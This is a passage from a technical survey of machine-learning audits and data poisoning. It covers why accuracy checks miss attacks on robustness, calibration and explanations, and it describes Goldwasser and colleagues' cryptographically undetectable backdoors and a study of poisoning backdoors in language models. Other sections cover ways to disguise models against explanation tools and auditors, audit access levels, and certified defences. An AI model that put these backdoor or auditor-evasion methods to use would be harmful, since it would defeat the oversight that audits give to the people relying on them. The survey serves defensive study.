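*FairZK* (2025) computes fairness from the model's parameters and aggregate information about the inputs instead of a specific dataset. The owner therefore can't choose individual rows, although the aggregate information must still be accurate. The proof is also much faster, and takes 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider cryptographic audits more intrusive than ordinary queries because they need the company's cooperation, and note that companies have not yet adopted them.

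## Why an audit of accuracy misses these attacks

Accuracy depends only on which label the model predicts for each test input. An attacker who leaves those predicted labels unchanged can change how stable, confident and explainable the predictions are without changing the accuracy score.

### What accuracy leaves open

Let $f_k(x)$ be the probability that a model gives label $k$ for input $x$. On $N$ test inputs with correct labels $y_n$, accuracy is

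$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k f_k(x_n) = y_n\big].$$

Accuracy is computed only at the $N$ test inputs, so it does not depend on how close each one is to an input that the model labels differently. It uses the predicted probabilities only to find the most likely class, whose probability may be 0.51 or 0.99. Its formula contains no derivatives, so it does not constrain the model's gradient, which the simplest saliency maps display.

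Two classifiers that take a single number $x$ as input illustrate this. Half the real inputs are at $x = -1$ with a negative label, and the other half are at $x = +1$ with a positive label. Each classifier computes a score $z$ and gives the positive label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Classifier A uses $z = 3x$ and classifier B uses $z = 0.5(x - 0.9)$.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
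| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Point where the label changes | 0 | 0.9 |
| Distance from +1 to that point | 1 | 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy against shifts of up to 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Confidence at +1 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Slope of the score | 3 | 0.5 |

The attacks on saliency maps showed that the slope can mislead people about which feature mattered when there are two or more features. This cannot happen when there is only one.

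More test data would not help, because it only makes the estimate of accuracy more precise. If a model gets 95% of 10,000 test inputs right, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, and with a million inputs it shrinks to about 0.04. A and B would still tie at 100% however many more inputs at −1 and +1 were tested. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy, because an adversary may leave the input unchanged, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum robust accuracy.

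The three properties that an accuracy audit misses require different measurements. An auditor can compute calibration from the same test run by recording probabilities as well as labels. To measure the distance to the decision boundary, the auditor has to run the model on inputs outside the test set. Measuring the gradient requires either access to the network itself or many extra queries close to each input.

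### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Adding a robustness test to the audit is not always enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside supplier. The bank can check accuracy on held-out applications, but the supplier keeps a secret key for altering a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The supplier could then sell these alterations to applicants.

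In their definition, an honest training method produces a classifier $h$, while the attacker produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input $x$ into a nearby $x'$ that gets the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. If the honest method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, the attacker's classifier is therefore indistinguishable from a robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example.

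One of the two main constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. A checking routine runs beside the original classifier and overrides its output when the signature is valid. If one string in $2^{128}$ is valid, a billion random tests would find one with a probability of about 3 in $10^{30}$. Any search that did better than random testing would have to forge a signature.

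This construction works with any training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The guarantee covers auditors who can only query the model. An auditor who reads the network's code might notice the checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

The other construction is hard to detect even for an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit computes $\cos(2\pi(g \cdot x + b))$ with random weights $g$ and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The attacker draws the random weights so that adding one secret vector to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about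 half a turn, which changes the sign of each cosine and of the final score. Telling these weights from ordinary random weights would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

Neither result covers an outsider who only contributes data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would usually be detected, because existing defences can find the statistical traces it leaves. Their second construction is also a proof of concept. Developers normally train all of a network's layers afterwards, and the paper leaves open whether the hidden weights could survive that training.

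Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoned labels cannot plant a backdoor of cryptographic strength. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the attack works, the trained model reacts only to triggers, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, planting and recovery both worked for a simple secret rule but did no better than chance for a cryptographically hard one.

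This preprint is of limited help against the attacks in earlier sections. It is about recovering a rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get before anyone suspects an attack, and it excludes poison that the attacker has optimized with the rule in mind. The attacks on certified radii and adversarial training have no trigger, so they leave no rule to recover.

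A customer can weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier over noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing, blocks any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Fine-tuning is less dependable, because an attacker can rebuild any network with the same outputs and a similar size so that gradient descent never alters it, though a customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

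The customer could also demand proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. Rabanser and colleagues consider existing zero-knowledge proofs of training infeasible for all but simple models.

### Which checks would reveal which attacks

The table shows how well six checks detect the attacks from earlier sections when the auditor has clean, independent test data and knows roughly what an unpoisoned model would score. "Trigger" means the check works only on inputs that contain the trigger. "Weakly" means the score moves, but often by too little to raise suspicion. A dash means the attack's design does not determine the effect and no published measurement appears to settle it.

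| Attack | Overall accuracy | Accuracy per class | Robust accuracy | Calibration error | Conformal set size by group | Explanations on independent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller certified radius for one class | Weakly | Yes | Yes, per class | – | – | – |
| Stability attack on adversarial training | No, it rises | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Backdoor against certifiers | Trigger | Trigger | Trigger | – | – | – |
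| Backdoor that makes language models uncertain | Trigger, for some models | – | – | Trigger | Trigger | – |
| Mirage (low confidence in a chosen region) | No | No | – | Yes, if the data cover the region | Probably | – |
| Training poison that changes chosen prediction sets | No | – | – | – | Only if the group contains the targets | – |
| Poisoned conformal calibration data | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
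| False saliency maps on every input | Weakly | – | – | – | – | Yes, with a deletion test |
| Saliency backdoor | Weakly | – | – | – | – | Trigger |
| Altered or selected background data | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model disguised against LIME and SHAP | Weakly | – | – | – | – | No |
| Fair-looking surrogate | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if computed on the real model |

No single check covers every row of the table. Even computing explanations on independent data does not detect the model disguised against LIME and SHAP. A seventh check that compares real outcomes between groups would reveal the discrimination that this disguise and the surrogate hide.

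Accuracy scores can reveal several of these attacks. Separate scores for each class would probably expose the attack on certified radii by Mehra and colleagues. The language-model backdoor by Zeng and colleagues made some models less accurate, but only when the trigger was present. Fang and Choromanska's backdoor against gradient maps lowered accuracy even on ordinary bird pictures. But a developer who had never trained a clean model on the same task might accept any of these scores as normal.

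A backdoor is harder to detect when its trigger is rare. No ordinary test set would contain a valid digital signature, but a photo filter or the phrase "The answer is" could appear in one by chance. Even then, ten false explanation maps among 1,000 would barely change an average, so the auditor would have to look at individual cases.

Many of the dashes are there because researchers tend to measure little beyond the property they attack. Tao and colleagues point out that none of the earlier poisoning papers they compared with had tested the robustness of its poisoned models. Some attacks may well damage several properties together. For instance, the attack on certified radii works by lowering the average probability that the network labels noisy copies correctly, so it should also lower the smoothed classifier's confidence, but Mehra and colleagues did not report calibration.

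### How the right measurement can still mislead

An average certified radius has no obvious ideal value, so the auditor needs a model trained on clean data for comparison. Retraining on the same data doesn't provide one. Mehra and colleagues trained five networks on poisoned ship images and got an average radius of 0.059, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A developer who trained all five would see consistent results and might attribute the small radius to the difficulty of the task.

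The same problem arises when the test data contain the poison too, as with held-out hypocritical images or a poisoned calibration set.

The owner may also control the evidence. Choosing which real people appear in the background data was enough to halve the apparent importance of gender. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes manipulation that needs no change to the data or the model. An owner can switch to another explanation method, change its settings, or rerun a method with random steps until it gives a convenient answer, and each answer may be technically correct.

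In one example, ten algorithms searched for changes that would have led to approval for a rejected loan applicant from an Australian dataset. One algorithm changed only the applicant's entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed almost every entry, including sex. One found no answer. A bank that wanted to keep sex out of the explanation could pick a different algorithm. Independent data would not prevent this, so the auditor also has to choose the method and its settings before seeing any results.

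Averages can also hide damage to a small group, as the conformal coverage example showed. Reporting each group separately solves this but takes more data. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points requires about 385 examples, so 20 groups of equal size need about 7,700 in total.

Measuring a property can even give an outside attacker a new target. Emde and colleagues note that operators of safety-critical systems regularly monitor calibration as well as accuracy, and may withdraw a model when either looks abnormal. An attacker who perturbs inputs to spoil calibration could therefore force a shutdown without changing any predicted label. A poisoner might do the same by raising calibration error, although most attacks described so far are designed to avoid notice.

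### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities.
- White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning.
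- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An auditor who sees only labels cannot compute calibration error. Without white-box access, an auditor is also likely to overestimate robust accuracy, because gradients make the search for harmful perturbations far more effective. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as slow, indirect versions of white-box ones. Access to the training data helps an auditor investigate poisoning directly.

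They also argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, can't guarantee that there are none. Randomized smoothing is a partial exception because its certificates come from queries alone, but each certificate covers only one input and those near it.

White-box access may not expose all of these attacks. Casper and colleagues argue that it makes explanations more reliable, partly because it allows methods that use gradients, but several of the attacks on saliency maps were built to fool those methods. An auditor who had every weight would still miss Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction.

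*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and is easy to repeat. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. It also says that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the company gives its users the same model and the same answers as the auditor, and research on fairwashing gives reason to doubt that companies will.

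Developers worry that deeper access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through an interface on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there. Auditors could also work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors.

### What laws and standards ask for

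Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

The article sets no numerical limits and does not mention calibration. Its security provisions concern unauthorized third parties, so they are much better suited to an outsider who poisons a dataset than to an owner who misleads an auditor. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

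NIST's nonbinding 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning groups attacks on predictive models by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy. It has no separate top-level category for damage to calibration or explanations, so an auditor who used it as a checklist could overlook that damage. An earlier NIST report, which Casper and colleagues quote, calls for explanations that correctly reflect the reason for an output. The explanations produced under most of the saliency attacks would fail that standard if someone tested them.

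Some rules target a single property. Casper and colleagues cite New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools. Such an audit can detect unequal outcomes, but it was not designed to find a shrunken certified radius or a false saliency map.

Little public evidence shows what evaluators measure. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits. Developers mostly evaluated their unreleased or proprietary models themselves and chose which methods and results to disclose. Outside auditors, when invited, generally got black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

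## What certified defences against poisoning guarantee

A certified defence proves a limit on how far poisoned training data could have changed a model's answers. The usual certificate guarantees that the predicted label for one test input is the same as it would have been without the attack, provided the attacker altered at most $k$ training examples, or altered each by no more than a fixed amount. The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data, because if the dataset at hand is within the limit of some unknown clean dataset, models trained on either one give that input the same label.

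### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and outputs the label with the most votes. As in *Reliable Prediction Sets*, an image's pixels determine which part it goes into, so inserting or deleting one image can change at most one vote.

Suppose that 70 of 100 classifiers vote for ship and 30 for truck. Each insertion or deletion can at worst turn one ship vote into a truck vote. After 19 of them the count is 51 to 49 and ship still wins, while a twentieth could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the label is safe against

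$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Altering an image counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers only nine altered images. Changing only an image's label leaves the image in the same part, so the guarantee covers 19 false labels.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half the MNIST test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10 the figure was nine, equivalent to altering four of the 50,000 images, far fewer than the attacks on certified radii and prediction sets altered. If the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels, each classifier can learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part of the data. This version tolerated over 300 false labels on CIFAR-10, but it does not protect against clean-label poison, which changes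 the images.

Better voting schemes may not improve these numbers much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples the task requires. If that is true, the paper concludes, partition-and-vote and its extension in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) are within a constant factor of the best possible, provided they use the most data-efficient classifier. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

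### What a certified label leaves open

After 19 changes in the example, the label is still ship, but its lead has fallen from 40 votes to 2. If the system reports the share of votes as its confidence, its confidence has fallen from 0.70 to 0.51. The 19 poisoned classifiers could vote this way on every similar input. If the system was right on 70% of those inputs, its calibration error would rise from zero to 0.19 with no change in accuracy.

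A developer could calculate a limit on this damage. Each insertion or deletion moves the share of votes by at most 0.01, so 19 of them leave it between 0.51 and 0.89. The same limit applies if the system averages the classifiers' probabilities instead of counting votes. The certificate for the label does not include this range, which is too wide to be of much use.

The certificate guarantees even less about robustness. Suppose the vote is 70 to 30 for an image but only 52 to 48 for a slightly perturbed version of it. Three changes to the training set could flip the label of the perturbed version. The decision boundary would then be very close to the original image, even though that image's label is certified against 19 changes.

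Averaging does not protect saliency maps either. Unlike probabilities, gradients have no upper limit, so one poisoned classifier could dominate the average of 100 gradient maps. No certificate for training data helps an auditor if the owner chose the background data, so the auditor still needs an independent set.

### Bounding the trained parameters

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single model trained in the ordinary way. For each parameter, the method computes an interval that must contain the final value, however an attacker changes up to $n$ examples in each batch by a bounded amount. If the size of each example's gradient is capped, the method also covers examples that the attacker adds, removes or changes by any amount.

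Every interval starts with zero width, because the developer knows the starting parameters. For each batch, the method bounds the gradient that each example could produce, assumes that the $n$ most harmful examples are poisoned, and widens the intervals to include every possible update. Suppose a batch has ten examples whose gradients for one parameter are all 1, and the attacker can move one of them anywhere between −1 and 3. The average gradient then lies between 0.8 and 1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter falls by 0.08 to 0.12, so its interval is 0.04 wide after one step and would be 4 wide after 100 such steps. If the batch had 100 examples and one was still poisoned, the interval would grow a tenth as fast.

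These intervals support a more general guarantee than a certified label. If $J$ is any quantity the attacker wants to increase, then

$$\max_{\tilde D}\; J\big(f_{\theta(\tilde D)}\big) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in [\theta_L,\, \theta_U]} J(f_\theta),$$

where $\tilde D$ ranges over all the datasets the attacker could have produced and $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$ contains all the parameters that training on them could reach. $J$ could be the calibration error or the difference between a saliency map and the original one. Sosnin and colleagues explicitly consider only general errors, errors on chosen inputs and backdoors.

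Certifying a label already involves much of the calculation needed for other goals. The method computes a range for each logit. If the gap between the logits of two labels always lies between 0.5 and 3, the label is guaranteed and the confidence must lie between 0.62 and 0.95. The method also computes intervals for the gradients at every layer. At the first layer, these describe how the loss responds to the input, which is close to what a gradient saliency map shows.

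The intervals quickly become too wide, because the method assumes the worst poisoning for each parameter separately, although no single poisoned dataset could produce all of these worst cases at once. In a comparison on MNIST with false labels, partition-and-vote certified at least as much at every attack size. In a larger test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a network for retinal scans on batches of 6,000 images, half of them from a rare disease class that an attacker might have poisoned. Once the attacker could change about 500 images per batch by 0.02 per pixel, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the network's accuracy before fine-tuning.

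*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes this slack by solving the attacker's problem exactly, so a failure to certify means a successful attack exists. Mixed-integer programs can take exponential time to solve in the worst case. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) keeps the intervals and extends them to differential privacy and to unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen examples from a model.

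### Certifying training and test changes together

Robustness is one secondary property that can be certified under poisoning. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) also uses intervals but lets the test input vary. It certifies an image only if every model that poisoning could have produced gives the correct label to every input within a distance $\epsilon'$ of that image. The decision boundary of even the worst poisoned model is therefore at least $\epsilon'$ away from a certified image.

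FullCert covers attacks that change every training image slightly, as the stability attack by Tao and colleagues does, but only if the changes are tiny. In a test on distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, the limit was 0.0001 per pixel for both training and test images. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an ordinary stored image is 1/255, or 39 times this limit, so an attacker who kept within the limit could not alter such an image at all. The changes made by Tao and colleagues' attack are over 300 times the limit. Even with so small a limit, FullCert certified only about 60% of test images when training started from scratch, while guessing would be right half the time. Results improved when training began from a network already trained on 100 clean images.

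The limits are small because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the range for each parameter can only grow during training. Enlarging the defence budget counters the stability attack at realistic sizes, but it does not certify the finished network.

### Removing the poison with noise

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, apply randomized smoothing to the training set instead of the test image. They add random noise to every training image, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images) and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this many times and take a vote among the classifiers. If a share $p_A$ of them gives the leading label, poison cannot change that label as long as the total change to the training set is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

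That total covers all the images together, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$ its limit is 0.58. Changing every pixel value in one CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 amounts to a distance of 1.74, so in this example the certificate would not cover even one image perturbed that much. The certificate also requires a lot of computation. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 models at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on a graphics processor. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise level.

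Denoising works much better in practice than the certificate guarantees. With very few training runs, it cut the success rates of seven clean-label attacks to between 0% and 16%. All seven aim to produce a wrong label, so these results don't show how well denoising would protect other properties. It might weaken the stability attack, since blurring the images restored some robustness in that case.

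### Subsampling, noise and limits on test inputs

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines these ideas. The attacker can alter a limited number of training examples, with separate limits on how far each image, each label and the test image can change. The defender draws a random sample of the training data, adds noise to it, trains a model on the result and applies the model to a noisy copy of the test image. The defender repeats this process and averages the probability of each label.

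An f-divergence, such as total variation distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Rose and Oprea bound the divergence between the distributions of noisy samples that the clean and poisoned datasets would produce. If the two distributions are close enough, the leading label can't change.

Suppose an attacker has altered 50 of 50,000 images and each model trains on 500 images drawn at random. About 61% of the samples contain no altered image, so the attack can shift a label's average probability by at most 0.39. A label with a probability of 0.90 would still have at least 0.51 and remain the most probable. If the attacker can move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, the largest possible shift falls to about 0.22 under the paper's formula. But the noise may also lower the initial 0.90, because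 it makes the images harder to learn from.

This calculation bounds the average probability as well as the label, so it could certify a range of confidence, but Rose and Oprea report only certified labels. Because the attacker may also alter the test image, each backdoor certificate implies a minimum distance from that image to the decision boundary, as with FullCert.

In the test on the digits 1 and 7, the method certified over 45% of images when the attacker could alter 2% of the training set and move each training and test image by a distance of 1. An earlier method that adds noise without subsampling certified essentially no images once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training set. Limiting the change to each image helped less as the allowed distance grew, and on the full MNIST dataset the certificate at a distance of 2 was almost the same as for unlimited changes. Mehra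 and colleagues' poison for MNIST could move an image farther than that, by up to 2.8.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Poisoning covered | What it certifies | Largest setting tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition-and-vote | A limited number of insertions and deletions | Label | CIFAR-10 and 43 classes of traffic signs | One model per part, up to 3,000 in one MNIST test |
| Parameter intervals | Up to $n$ examples per batch | Range of each parameter, and from it labels or error | Last layers of a steering network for cars | Usually less than twice ordinary training |
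| FullCert | A tiny change to every training image | Label of every input close to the test image | Two MNIST digits | One model, trained with intervals |
| Denoising | A limited total change to the images, with labels intact | Label, with high probability | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 models |
| Subsampling with noise | A limited number of altered examples, each within set limits | Label, with high probability, also for a perturbed test image | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 models for CIFAR-10, 10,000 for MNIST |

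### Certificates for calibration and explanations

No published certificate appears to bound calibration error or the accuracy of explanations over every way an attacker could have poisoned the training data. Two papers from 2026 certify related properties.

*CalCErt* (2026) bounds how far the calibration of a fixed, already trained model can worsen in each confidence bin when an adversary perturbs medical images. It estimates how steeply the model's confidence changes around each image and adds the result to the calibration error measured on ordinary data. If poisoning had already damaged the model's calibration, the measured error would include that damage, but *CalCErt* would not limit how bad the damage could have been.

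Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can have identical accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage while their explanations differ by any chosen amount. Their proof adds a large weight to a feature that is always zero in the test data, much like the two-feature example for saliency maps. Their explanation certificate measures how far a model's sensitivity to each feature has drifted from a reference profile. The certificate can reveal a manipulated model if the reference is trustworthy, but a reference from an already poisoned model would hide the damage. The certificate also does not bound what poisoning could do.

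Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs access to the model's internals to detect such a difference. But their theorem covers only auditors who observe predictions on data from the test distribution. An auditor who can choose inputs could set the unused feature to 1 and see the output change, as with Anders and colleagues' altered lending model.

### Detecting and removing poisoned examples

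Developers can also try to find the poison and delete it before training. Most filters look for one of a few signals:

- **Wrong labels.** The label disagrees with a person's judgement or with the labels of similar examples.
- **High loss or harmful influence.** The model finds the example hard to fit, or training on it makes chosen predictions worse.
- **Outliers.** The example's internal representation in the network differs from those of the rest of its class.
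- **Triggers.** The same patch or phrase recurs in examples that share a label.

Attacks on secondary properties such as robustness can evade defences that look for high loss, reduced accuracy or outliers. Tao and colleagues' hypocritical perturbations keep the correct labels, contain no trigger and are designed to lower the loss. In a mixed dataset, a filter that removes the examples with the highest loss would tend to remove clean images and keep poisoned ones. A filter that keeps whatever improves validation accuracy could also keep the poison, because it raises clean accuracy. Outlier detection needs a clean majority for comparison, but Mehra and colleagues poisoned every training image of the target class. A developer could look for unusually low loss instead, although an attacker who expected this could weaken the perturbations.

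Filtering also does not help when the attack depends on the training loss, because a supplier may train a network to produce false saliency maps using only clean images.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) argues that any attack that works must leave a detectable trace. Its test uses conformal prediction to compare a dataset known to be clean with a suspect one. For each possible label of an input, the test computes a p-value under each dataset, which is high if the label fits that dataset well, and keeps the smaller of the two. If the largest of these across all labels is low, no label fits both datasets well, and the test flags the input.

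The table gives two made-up cases for a picture of a ship, with an alarm threshold of 0.05.

| Attack | Clean data: ship, truck | Suspect data: ship, truck | Test result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the label to truck | 0.80, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.70 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Only makes the model less certain | 0.80, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | No |

The proof applies only to attacks of the kind in the first row, because the paper's definition requires an effective attack to replace the label that fits the clean data with a different one. The proof also assumes that the clean data are exchangeable, and its limit on false alarms, 9.75% at this threshold, assumes that the two datasets are independent. They were not independent in the experiments, where the suspect set was the clean set with some examples poisoned.

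On patched photographs and traffic signs, the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were within 1.2 percentage points of the best earlier detector's. But Esfandiari and colleagues measured these rates on 500 inputs with the trigger and 500 without it. A developer who has never seen the trigger would have no triggered inputs to test.
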